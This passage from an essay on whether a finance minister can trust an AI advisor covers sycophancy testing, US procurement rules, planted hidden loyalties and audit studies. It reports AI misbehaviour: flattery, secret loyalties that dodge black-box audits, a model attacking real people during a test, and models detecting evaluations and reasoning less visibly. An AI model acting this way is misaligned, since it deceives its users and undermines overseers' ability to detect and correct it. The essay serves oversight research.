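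Hiding the minister's view is harder if the advisor remembers earlier conversations or knows the minister's speeches. The staff can use a copy with no memory of those conversations and describe the country and its government without naming either. The advisor can't weigh taxpayers against savers without knowing the minister's priorities, so the staff may still need to explain those, but they can leave out what the minister believes about the banks.

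The staff can also measure flattery by giving the same bank data to three groups of fresh copies of the advisor. They could tell one group that the minister fears a run, tell another that the minister thinks bailouts are a waste of money, and tell the third nothing about the minister's views. Suppose the advisor puts the chance of a run without the guarantee at 80 percent in the first group, 40 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third, and the chance with the guarantee at 10 percent in all three. If L is the harm of a run and the guarantee costs 0.35 × L, it is worth issuing on the first and third estimates. On the second, its benefit is only 0.3 × L, so telling the advisor about the minister's dislike of bailouts would have reversed its advice.

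Egorov and Sonin show in theory that the staff can also use such a test to work out how strongly the advice responds to the facts, even though they can't change the facts themselves. To do this, they vary the user's stated hopes separately from the user's stated beliefs. Nobody appears to have tried this on a real ministry's advisor.

Asking the advisor to argue the opposite case is less reliable because, as with any devil's advocate, only the facts it raises count as evidence. The staff could get more honest criticism of the minister's own plan by presenting it as an unnamed official's proposal and asking whether it should go ahead.

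Developers can reduce sycophancy in training by penalizing answers that conform to a user's mistakes, as the Asser Institute suggests for military systems. The danger there is severe, because a sycophantic system might confirm an officer's mistaken belief that a target is clear of civilians. But this training could also produce a model that contradicts users when they are right, so a ministry should test its advisor on cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong.

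All these tests assume that the advisor behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes a test, which may not be true of a model that is hiding a bias.

### US purchasing rules on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be nonpartisan and not slant answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Contracts must say that if an agency cancels because a model breaks these rules, the supplier pays for shutting it down. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the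 principles into their contracts and to request documents that explain how the models work.

The disclosure requirements could help the finance minister's counterparts in Washington, because staff who can read an advisor's standing instructions may find a slant that would otherwise take hundreds of paired prompts to detect. The neutrality principle is harder to defend because it names ideas from one side of American politics as dogma and none from the other. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the government was using its buying power to push companies toward its own views. A company that fears losing contracts might also teach its model to avoid accurate statements the administration dislikes, violating the first principle to satisfy the second.

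Agencies would also struggle to tell whether a supplier had complied. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic concedes there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. An agency that relied on suppliers' own tests would let each company choose the standard it had to meet.

The order does little about flattery. It bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user's prompt calls for them. An advisor that agreed with whatever political view a president expressed might therefore meet the neutrality principle, and only the general duty to be truthful would prohibit the flattery.

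## Detecting hidden loyalties and auditing the advisor

Tests for slant and flattery show how an advisor behaves only in the situations the staff thought to test, but the minister needs to know how it will behave during the bank run. An advisor might slant its advice only when a bank that holds its maker's cash is failing, and a perfect record on routine questions would not reveal this. The staff can test the advisor on an invented case of this kind, but a real crisis also has live payment data, a frightened cabinet and billions at stake, and any of these could lead the advisor to behave differently than it did in the test.

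A model's good behavior can also fail to carry over to a new situation without anyone intending it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic sells Claude and would like its training to work, so this admission is more credible than a reassurance would be.

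A model's answers may not predict its actions. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the hacking test it was undergoing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Asking an advisor whether it would put its maker first is therefore a poor way to find out.

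### Loyalties that someone plants

A hidden loyalty is an undisclosed disposition to favor some party or goal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organization Forethought on how a few people could use AI to seize power, compares a secretly loyal AI system to a spy. Such a system would appear to serve one institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely to plant such loyalties, though officials, senior employees and foreign states could also do so.

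Loyalties could also pass from one model to the next. If a company's internal AI systems were loyal to its chief executive, the executive could have them build the same loyalty into their successors. A ministry might then buy an advisor whose loyalty began two generations earlier, in a model that only the company ever used. Auditors who examined only the finished product, and not the earlier models, would have missed the best chance to catch it.

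Many of Forethought's scenarios involve robots that replace soldiers, but bad advice could also do great damage. A secretly loyal system could mislead its beneficiary's opponents on technical and strategic questions. If a country's officers all relied on one advisor, whoever controlled it could have every copy simultaneously urge them to support a coup. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the evidence behind them comes from laboratory demonstrations. In 2025, Forethought believed that planted deception was still basic and easy to discover. It expected deception to become easier to plant as AI systems took over AI development, and was unsure whether detection would keep up.

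A planted loyalty calls for a different investigation from unintended misalignment. It has a beneficiary, so investigators can list suspects and look for payments, messages or altered code. The threat of prison may also deter people from planting one. Unintended misalignment leaves no such evidence, although the AI's developers are more likely to help investigators look for the problem.

### What an audit can examine

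Forethought recommends giving auditors access to a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code, its change history and the logs.

The training data and standing instructions show what the developers tried to teach the model. In the bank case, auditors might find hundreds of training conversations in which the model persuades officials to rescue one particular bank, or an instruction to present deposit guarantees favorably. But models can learn things that no single document reveals, so auditors could read all the data and still not foresee how the model would behave.

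Auditors also need a chain of custody, a record of who handled the model between its training and tonight's answer. Without one, the ministry could be using a different model from the one they examined. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the model right after training, a short string of characters calculated from the billions of numbers that make up the model. Changing any of those numbers would almost certainly change the fingerprint. This can expose later tampering, but not a loyalty that was already there, and it doesn't cover the instructions or software around the model. Forethought therefore also suggests splitting development among separate teams and having several people review all the code, so that nobody could easily plant a loyalty alone.

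Carl Shulman doubts that such records can ever be conclusive. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the host suggested that two suspicious parties could inspect all the training data and retrain the model to check that they get the same result. Shulman called this too optimistic, because people have managed to hide flaws in software whose code anyone could read. He thinks even a record of every change and every team meeting might not be enough. Still, each extra record is another place where a conspirator might slip up.

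Testing the advisor's behavior requires the least cooperation from its maker. Auditors can try thousands of situations, including ones where a captured advisor would have reason to slant its answers, as in the paired-prompt tests for favoritism. This should reveal a loyalty that often affects the answers, but will miss one that appears only in situations nobody tried.

Auditors can also look inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces patterns of numbers called activations, and researchers can match some of these patterns to concepts. Suppose the pattern for the supplier's name appeared while the advisor was weighing the guarantee, even though the question didn't mention the supplier. The auditors would have good reason to look further, but the pattern wouldn't show that the supplier's interests had changed the advice. They could also miss an important pattern because nobody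 has worked out what it represents.

### How well auditors find planted secrets

Researchers test audits by planting a secret in a model and having other people look for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the secret. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. A test with four teams and one secret is too small to establish a general success rate, but a ministry that can only question its advisor is in much the same position as the team that failed.

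Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could write about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) while investigating. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

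| What the AI auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and records of standard automated tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

The honesty tool made the auditor less effective because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest group and 22.2 percent with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real advisor with a hidden loyalty would resemble.

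The right tool sometimes made a large difference. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, much as an advisor might flatter only the finance minister. The auditor rarely discovered this favoritism through conversation alone. One tool had the models write the user's side of a conversation, and they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. Following this clue, the auditor found the favoritism in 14 of 16 attempts on one model and 15 of 16 on another.

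Looking inside the models helped less than one might hope. For one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, a tool that read its activations raised the auditor's success rate from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. Two tools that used only the model's text raised it to 15 in 16.

Ten guesses is generous, because a ministry that received ten accusations wouldn't know which to believe. Every model in the test had a secret, so the results don't show how often the auditor would accuse an innocent one. A stronger auditor with more time would probably find more, but Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training.

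Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a case closer to the minister's fear. They gave models of three sizes a loyalty to a particular politician. The models behaved normally except in certain circumstances, when they encouraged users to take extreme, harmful actions that would benefit the politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of new conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 in 40 similar conversations without the trigger.

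Five methods of questioning the models found nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew the trigger. When the auditor knew the politician but not the trigger, success rates ranged from 0 to 17 percent, depending on the model and method. Each figure comes from only 30 responses, so differences between the methods may be due to chance.

When an automated auditor was given both the politician and the trigger, it drew out the loyal behavior in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three models. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations even before Lamerton and Roger had trained it, so auditors need comparisons. When Lamerton and Roger put different politicians' names into the questions, one model gave loyal answers 18 percent of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8 percent of the time for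 four others.

A ministry could use the same comparison to search for an unknown beneficiary. With 50 suspects, 40 possible triggers and 20 conversations for each combination, it would need 40,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for moderately long lists. The search would also fail if the lists left out the actual beneficiary or trigger.

Checking the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When Lamerton and Roger had planted one in eight of the training conversations, seven in the sample got the highest rating, and five of those were planted. When they had planted one in 32, three got the highest rating, and one of those was planted. Finding a single planted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. But each sample also had two false alarms, about 2 percent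 of its harmless conversations. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. Slanted advice about banks would probably also be harder to spot than encouragement to commit violence.

### Advisors that suspect a test

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This makes good behavior in a test less reassuring, although a model that considers this possibility does not necessarily behave differently because of it.

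Suppose a captured advisor would slant half its answers to sensitive questions unless it suspected a test, and that it would suspect a test 96 percent of the time when tested. It would then slant only 2 percent of its test answers. Ten clean test answers to sensitive questions would lower the chance of capture from 5 percent to only 4.1 percent, compared with 0.005 percent in the earlier example.

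Järviniemi and colleagues sensibly recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model believes that nothing is real. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often concluded for invalid reasons that the people it was attacking were simulated. An advisor that mistook a real bank run for an exercise could do enormous damage.

Auditors can sometimes see a model's suspicions in the reasoning it writes before answering, but this is becoming less dependable. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on interviews with 25 experts and predicted that AI oversight would weaken unless developers and governments acted. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many properties that make models easier to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.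 Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If this continues, auditors will have to rely more on reading activations, which was not yet the most effective method in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues.

### Who should do the auditing

A company that audits its own model has a conflict of interest, so Forethought prefers independent auditors. If a company refuses them full access, its own team could do a deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one. If a government's auditors do the work, the opposition could suspect them of approving an advisor that favors the ruling party.

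Shulman proposes having people trusted by each faction help build, train or audit the models. He compares this to US election supervision, which includes both parties because a referee from one party would not be credible. He also imagines computer scientists on the left and the right each training a model to predict events accurately, then examining its internals to see what it represents as true. If both groups got the same answer, people who couldn't follow the work would still have reason to believe it, much as they can trust scientists of different religions who agree on when dinosaurs lived. This would require much better methods for reading internals than auditors have now, and the answers could still match because both models had the same errors.

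Rival auditors, like rival advisors, have little reason to expose something that benefits both sides, such as a loyalty to a bank that donates to both parties. A joint body that needs agreement can also deadlock, as the US Federal Election Commission often has. Letting each team publish its own findings would be safer.

A country that relies on a foreign model is in a weaker position. Shulman counts agreements between a country that leads in AI and one that lags among the hardest cases. The lagging country can't assess the leader's model well by itself, and the leader may refuse to hand the model over because it provides bargaining power. Even full access might not be enough. Shulman points out that Russian or Chinese agencies could search Windows for American backdoors, and finding one would justify distrust, but they couldn't reliably find them all.

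He suggests that the weaker country's own models could cross-examine the stronger model under strict rules, such as filming every experiment and requiring consistent answers. He expects this to close only part of the gap, which fits Engels' estimate that oversight through debate succeeds about half the time when one system is much stronger. The country could also download a model and run it on its own machines. It could then check the model's fingerprint and inspect its internals, though it might have to accept weaker advice and would often lack the training data. Buying a second advisor from a rival power would also help, because the two suppliers are less likely to share a loyalty.

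A deeper problem is that auditors increasingly rely on AI themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator in their tests, and Lamerton and Roger used it to check the training data. An AI auditor from the same company as the advisor might share the advisor's hidden loyalty. The ministry could have a third system audit the auditor, but would then need a reason to trust that system.

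This regress can stop when the auditor finds something people can check. If an AI auditor points to a training conversation that promotes the failing bank, an official can read the conversation without trusting the auditor. Lamerton and Roger did this in their questioning tests, reviewing by hand every case of loyal behavior that an AI judge had flagged.

When an auditor reports that the advisor has no hidden loyalties, the ministry has no specific finding to check, so it needs to know how often the auditor misses them. An independent team could plant loyalties in copies of the advisor and count how many the auditor finds. If the auditor finds 58 percent of them and never raises a false alarm, a clean report cuts the chance that the advisor has a hidden loyalty from 5 percent to 2.2 percent. If it finds only 22 percent, the chance falls to 3.9 percent. The team can measure these detection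 rates by counting known cases, without trusting another AI system, but applying them to the real advisor assumes that real loyalties are no harder to find than planted ones.

Rival parties that use different tools could also stop the regress. Shulman expects that once AI is a mature technology, each party will be able to train its own trustworthy advisors from textbook knowledge. Until then, a ministry could have auditors from opposing factions check its advisor with AI systems from competing companies. A hidden loyalty would then go undetected only if every auditor missed it, which is much less likely unless their tools share a blind spot or the auditors collude.

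Nearly all of this work has to happen before a crisis. With eleven hours left, the staff can read the earlier audit reports and, if the advisor runs on the ministry's own machines, check that its fingerprint matches that of the model the auditors examined.

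## Whether distrust of machine advice is irrational

Even a good audit leaves some chance that the advisor is misaligned or captured. Ignoring its advice for that reason may still be a mistake, because psychologists have collected evidence since the 1950s that people often do worse when they overrule a machine.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928, the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 parolees. Burgess predicted each man's behavior by counting how many of 21 factors, such as the number of earlier offenses, were in his favor. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than this count did but predicted failure much worse, even though they gave no verdict on many of the harder cases.

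In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula, and the formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the count to 136 studies of health and human behavior. The formula clearly won in 64, the experts won in 8, and they were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more.

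Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were on average about 10 percent more accurate than experts. The experts' experience made no difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person they were assessing. This should worry a ministry whose officials want to overrule a forecast about a failing bank because its directors sounded confident on the phone.

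But these formulas were much easier to trust than the minister's advisor. Anyone could read Burgess's 21 factors and redo the count, and researchers could test the formula on thousands of similar cases. The studies are good evidence for preferring a tested formula to an expert's intuition, but weak evidence for following an AI system in a kind of crisis it has rarely faced, when nobody can read its reasoning.

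### Losing faith after an error

People often reject formulas that would serve them well. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments to find out why. In the first, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real applicants had gone on to do. They could earn a dollar for each accurate prediction, up to ten dollars, but first had to choose whether to bet on their own predictions or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some participants made 15 practice predictions, some saw 15 of the model's, some did both and some did neither. All but the last group also learned how the applicants had turned out.

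The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's on the admissions task, and 90 to 97 percent larger when ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not similarly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves.

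Across the experiments, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and the model did better for 610 of them. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen its predictions, although in one experiment the difference could have been due to chance.

Losing confidence in an advisor after an error can be rational. Suppose the minister thinks an advisor is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90 percent of the time, or mediocre, meaning right 60 percent of the time. If its first answer is wrong, the chance that it is good should fall from 50 percent to 20 percent, because a mediocre advisor errs four times as often. But if it gets 13 of its first 15 answers right, the chance that it is good should rise to 92 percent, despite the two errors. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research had a record of 10 or 15 predictions to judge the model by, and many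 could have compared it with their own worse record. They mistakenly reacted to the model's errors without comparing them with the alternative.

In later experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This could help a ministry whose staff refuse to use a good forecasting system. But it could also falsely reassure a minister, because being able to adjust the size of a recommended guarantee by a few percent doesn't show that the guarantee is a good idea.

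### Trusting too much and too little

Other experiments found that people favored advice from algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People moved their guesses 45 percent of the way toward this figure if told it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent if told it came from other people. In another experiment, 88 percent of participants preferred to bet on an algorithm over another person, and 66 percent preferred to bet on it over their own judgment.

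Logg and colleagues' results are compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues', because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. The results also don't show that people trusted the algorithm too much. Its advice was really the average of 415 people's guesses, so anyone who moved their own estimate only 45 percent of the way toward it was giving it too little weight.

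Professionals may be harder to persuade than the public. Logg and colleagues gave 70 people who worked in US national security the same questions and advice as ordinary participants. The professionals gave little weight to the advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants. That comparison rests on only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice gave a 12 percent chance to an event that then happened. But *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also notes in its literature review that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in a field, so the ministry's bank supervisors may resist the advisor more than the minister does.

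The same people can trust a machine too little and too much. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time when the AI was right, while people whose first answer was right switched 20 percent of the time when the AI was wrong.

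The first situation arose in 21 percent of all cases and the second in 13 percent, so the advice raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points (0.34 × 21 − 0.20 × 13). Always following it would have raised accuracy by 8 points. People gained from the advice but were not good enough at telling when to take it.

Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person breaking any tie. When they simulated this with the existing data, it was about 4.5 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. But it was about 12 points less accurate in cases where the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. A ministry with an honest advisor could sensibly use this method for thousands of routine decisions. The method offers much less protection against an advisor that is deliberately wrong about one decision.

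Two analyses help explain why people accept machine advice in some situations but not others. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI only when they thought it was more capable than a human and that the decision did not require attention to individual circumstances. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another analysis, in which people preferred human advice when they had to act on it but rated human and AI advice about equally when they were only evaluating it.

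It makes sense to be more cautious about advice one must act on, since an onlooker loses nothing if the advice is wrong. But bad advice from a human can do as much harm as bad advice from a machine, so the need to act is a reason to examine all advice more carefully. It is a reason to prefer human advisors only if their advice is more likely to be sound.

Recent experiments also suggest that people have trouble adjusting for what an AI doesn't know or gets wrong. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment in which decision-makers with private information weighed AI advice naively, and a 2025 experiment in which warnings helped people correct AI forecasts for unusual cases. Carro and colleagues found that AI consultants made people more confident but no more accurate.

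The advisors studied by Dietvorst, Logg and Berger had no motive to mislead anyone. Researchers built the admissions model from the same kind of data that participants saw, and produced the 163-pound advice by averaging guesses. Such experiments can show that people do worse when they distrust honest advice, but not how much a minister should allow for the possibility that the advice is dishonest.

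### How much risk of corruption a decision can bear

Let p be the chance that tonight's advice is corrupted, meaning that a misaligned or captured advisor has steered the minister toward the wrong option. Let G be the gain from following the advice if it is sound. L, which earlier stood for the harm of a bank run, will now stand for the loss from following the advice if it is corrupted. The minister gains on average by following the advice if

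(1 − p) × G > p × L.

If p is 5 percent, this is true as long as the possible loss is less than 19 times the possible gain (0.95 / 0.05).

| Chance that the advice is corrupted | Largest acceptable loss, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |

A minister can therefore be right to reject advice that is probably sound, but rejecting everything the advisor recommends would be foolish. If the advisor suggests sending extra inspectors to three banks, and the worst result would be a wasted week, the minister should probably send them even if p is 20 percent.

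The relevant p is the chance that this particular advice is corrupted, which can be much higher than the share of advisors that are captured. Suppose an unlimited guarantee is the right choice in one banking crisis out of five. A loyal advisor recommends it only in those crises, while a captured one always recommends it because its maker keeps cash at a failing bank. If 5 percent of advisors are captured, then in 1,000 crises the loyal ones recommend the guarantee 190 times, always correctly, and the captured ones recommend it 50 times, 40 of them wrongly. So p is 40 out of 240, or about 17 percent, and the largest acceptable loss falls from 19 times the gain to 5 times.

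Suppose a sound guarantee would save the country 10 billion and a corrupted recommendation would cost it 100 billion. With p at 17 percent, the minister should not guarantee all deposits immediately. The minister could instead wait for an independent check that catches 80 percent of corrupted advice and never rejects sound advice, although the delay would cost 5 billion if the guarantee was needed. Another option is a limited guarantee for one week, which would do less good but could lose at most 20 billion.

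| Option | Result if the advice is sound | Average result if it is corrupted | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited guarantee at once | +10 billion | −100 billion | −8.3 billion |
| Wait for the check, then decide | +5 billion | −20 billion | +0.8 billion |
| One-week limited guarantee | +6 billion | −20 billion | +1.7 billion |
| One-week guarantee, made unlimited only if the advice passes the check | +10 billion | −36 billion | +2.3 billion |

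The last option does best because the limited guarantee gives the ministry time to make the check. But the run will continue if savers don't believe a promise that may lapse in a week.

If waiting would cost more than 6 billion in this example, the minister would do better to ignore the advice than to wait for the check. Delay can also be a reason to act on advice that nobody has checked. If p were only 5 percent, giving an unlimited guarantee immediately would be worth 4.5 billion on average, while waiting for the check would be worth only 3.75 billion.

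Larger stakes do not by themselves justify more distrust, because multiplying G and L by 100 leaves the rule unchanged. But p is likely to rise with the stakes, because a captured advisor may behave well until a decision is worth the risk of discovery. The possible loss may also grow faster than the possible gain, since a rescue can at best save the banks, while a disastrous one could bankrupt the state. The rule also relies on averages, which suit a ministry that makes many similar decisions but not a government facing one that could bankrupt the state, because it could not make up that loss on later decisions.

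The weak point of the calculation is the estimate of p, because audits can detect some hidden loyalties but can't measure the risk precisely. The minister can still calculate how low p must be for following the advice to make sense. If the possible loss is 10 times the gain, p must be below about 9 percent, and the staff can discuss whether they believe it is.

### What trustworthy advice might have prevented

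Shulman's account of COVID-19 on 80,000 Hours shows how much a government could lose without an AI advisor it trusts. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion and thinks it would have been worth spending up to $100 billion a year on prevention. In his scenario, AI advisors warn governments before the pandemic about the possible damage and the value of prevention. When the first patients reach hospitals in Wuhan, AI advisors tell local officials that reporting the outbreak is best for the country, and this advice protects the officials from blame for causing alarm. Other advisors show China's national leaders how much the outbreak could hurt them.

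The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped others from testing for the virus while its own test was faulty and late. Shulman imagines an advisor showing the president how this would hurt his chances of reelection and telling him to overrule the agency. The advisor would also have recommended spending at least ten times as much on early vaccine production and testing vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers.

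The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable however intelligent the advisor is, that many people would not believe its advice, and that an opposition party could ask its own AI how to delay the vaccine. Shulman replied that some people forecast such things better than others, so the questions must be at least partly answerable. He added that leaders wouldn't need to convince everyone, because they could act on advice from systems that their own allies had built or audited. He also argued that sabotage works mainly when voters blame the wrong party, and that good AI advice would help them see who was responsible.

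Shulman's first reply is convincing, but the second assumes that an audit by allies would be good enough. Little of the advice in his scenario is superhuman. He says that the people who best understood vaccines were more likely to think they could arrive much faster than before, and the CDC's critics knew without an AI that its test was faulty. Governments lacked advice that everyone found credible, and an AI advisor could supply that only if people had good reason to trust the advisor.

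Shulman also expects politicians to cite AI advice to deflect blame for controversial decisions. This could help a minister who is afraid to do the right thing, or equally one who wants to avoid responsibility for a bad decision.

If AI systems began to design ever more capable successors, progress could become too fast to control. Goldhaber hopes that trusted advisors using the same reliable methods could warn every government of this danger, and that each government would know its rivals had received the same warning. Goldhaber doesn't want anyone to build advisors to promote this conclusion, since that would destroy the trust the plan depends on.

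Goldhaber lists two ways the plan could fail besides flattery, biased makers, false claims of truthfulness and the difficulty of validating advice. People might gradually hand over their decisions to advisors, and developers might make AI more powerful faster than they can make it trustworthy. In a later post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber adds that some groups might listen to cautious advisors while others race ahead.

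Shared methods also carry a risk that Goldhaber doesn't list. If every government's advisor reasons the same way, a single error could mislead all the advisors at once, and their agreement would make the error look like a fact.

### Institutions that can catch a mistake

Bryson puts more weight on the institutions around a leader than on the advisor. She set out her views in an interview after a dispute in South Korea. In October 2026, President Lee Jae Myung used an answer from Google's Gemini to defend his plan to invite the heads of two new law enforcement agencies to Cabinet meetings (Son, 2026, *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs*). Opposition politicians then shared Gemini answers that they said supported their own concerns about the agencies' independence (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). Lee said he had used Gemini to check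 legal facts, not to decide how to govern.

When both sides can quote the same model, its support is weak evidence for either. But because Lee was open about using Gemini, his opponents could question it themselves and publish what they found. President Trump said in September that he uses AI but declined to explain how, as Han (2026) reported in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, so outsiders don't know what advice he received and can't check it.

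Bryson thinks leaders should always say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. For hard questions in her own work, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. She also argues that using AI well and making sensitive government decisions well have separate rules, and that a leader who uses AI for such a decision must follow both. For example, a finance minister who consulted an advisor would still have to ask parliament for money.

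These rules are useful even if nobody knows p. Requiring parliament to approve the guarantee gives people outside the ministry a chance to find a flaw in the advice, and letting parliament end the guarantee early limits the loss if they find the flaw only after approval. Shulman's imagined advisor would help leaders overrule slow institutions, which would have saved lives in the case of the CDC's test. But a corrupted advisor would also recommend overruling any institution that obstructed it. A leader should therefore be especially suspicious of a recommendation to bypass the people who could check it.

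### Distrust that responds to evidence

Distrust is reasonable if the right evidence would change it. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reexamined a study that had concluded that people always prefer human medical providers to AI. People preferred the human only when the AI and the human had performed equally well in the past. When they knew that the AI had done better, they clearly preferred the AI. Their distrust responded to evidence. In Dietvorst and colleagues' study, by contrast, people saw a model outperform them and still bet on themselves.

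A minister could apply this test by writing down, before an audit or a check, what each result would change. If p is 5 percent, passing the check described above should lower it to about 1 percent and raise the largest acceptable loss from 19 to 95 times the gain. If the possible loss is 30 times the gain, the minister should reject the advice before the check and follow it once it passes. A minister who would still reject it must have some other objection and should state it.

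Trust in machine advice, like distrust, should depend on evidence. Suppose an advisor's last ten errors about banks all favored the bank where its maker keeps its cash. If each error were equally likely to favor or harm that bank, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. A minister who still trusts the advisor after seeing this pattern, or who doesn't ask for new tests after the supplier replaces the model, is not basing that trust on evidence.

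The minister should hold human advisors to the same standard. It would be inconsistent to demand an audit of the AI system but accept the word of a former banker who owns shares in the failing bank.

Sometimes there is no new evidence because the supplier won't let anyone collect it. If the supplier refuses an audit it could easily permit, the minister should not become less distrustful just because time has passed without a scandal. The refusal is a reason for more distrust, since a supplier with nothing to hide would usually gain from an audit.
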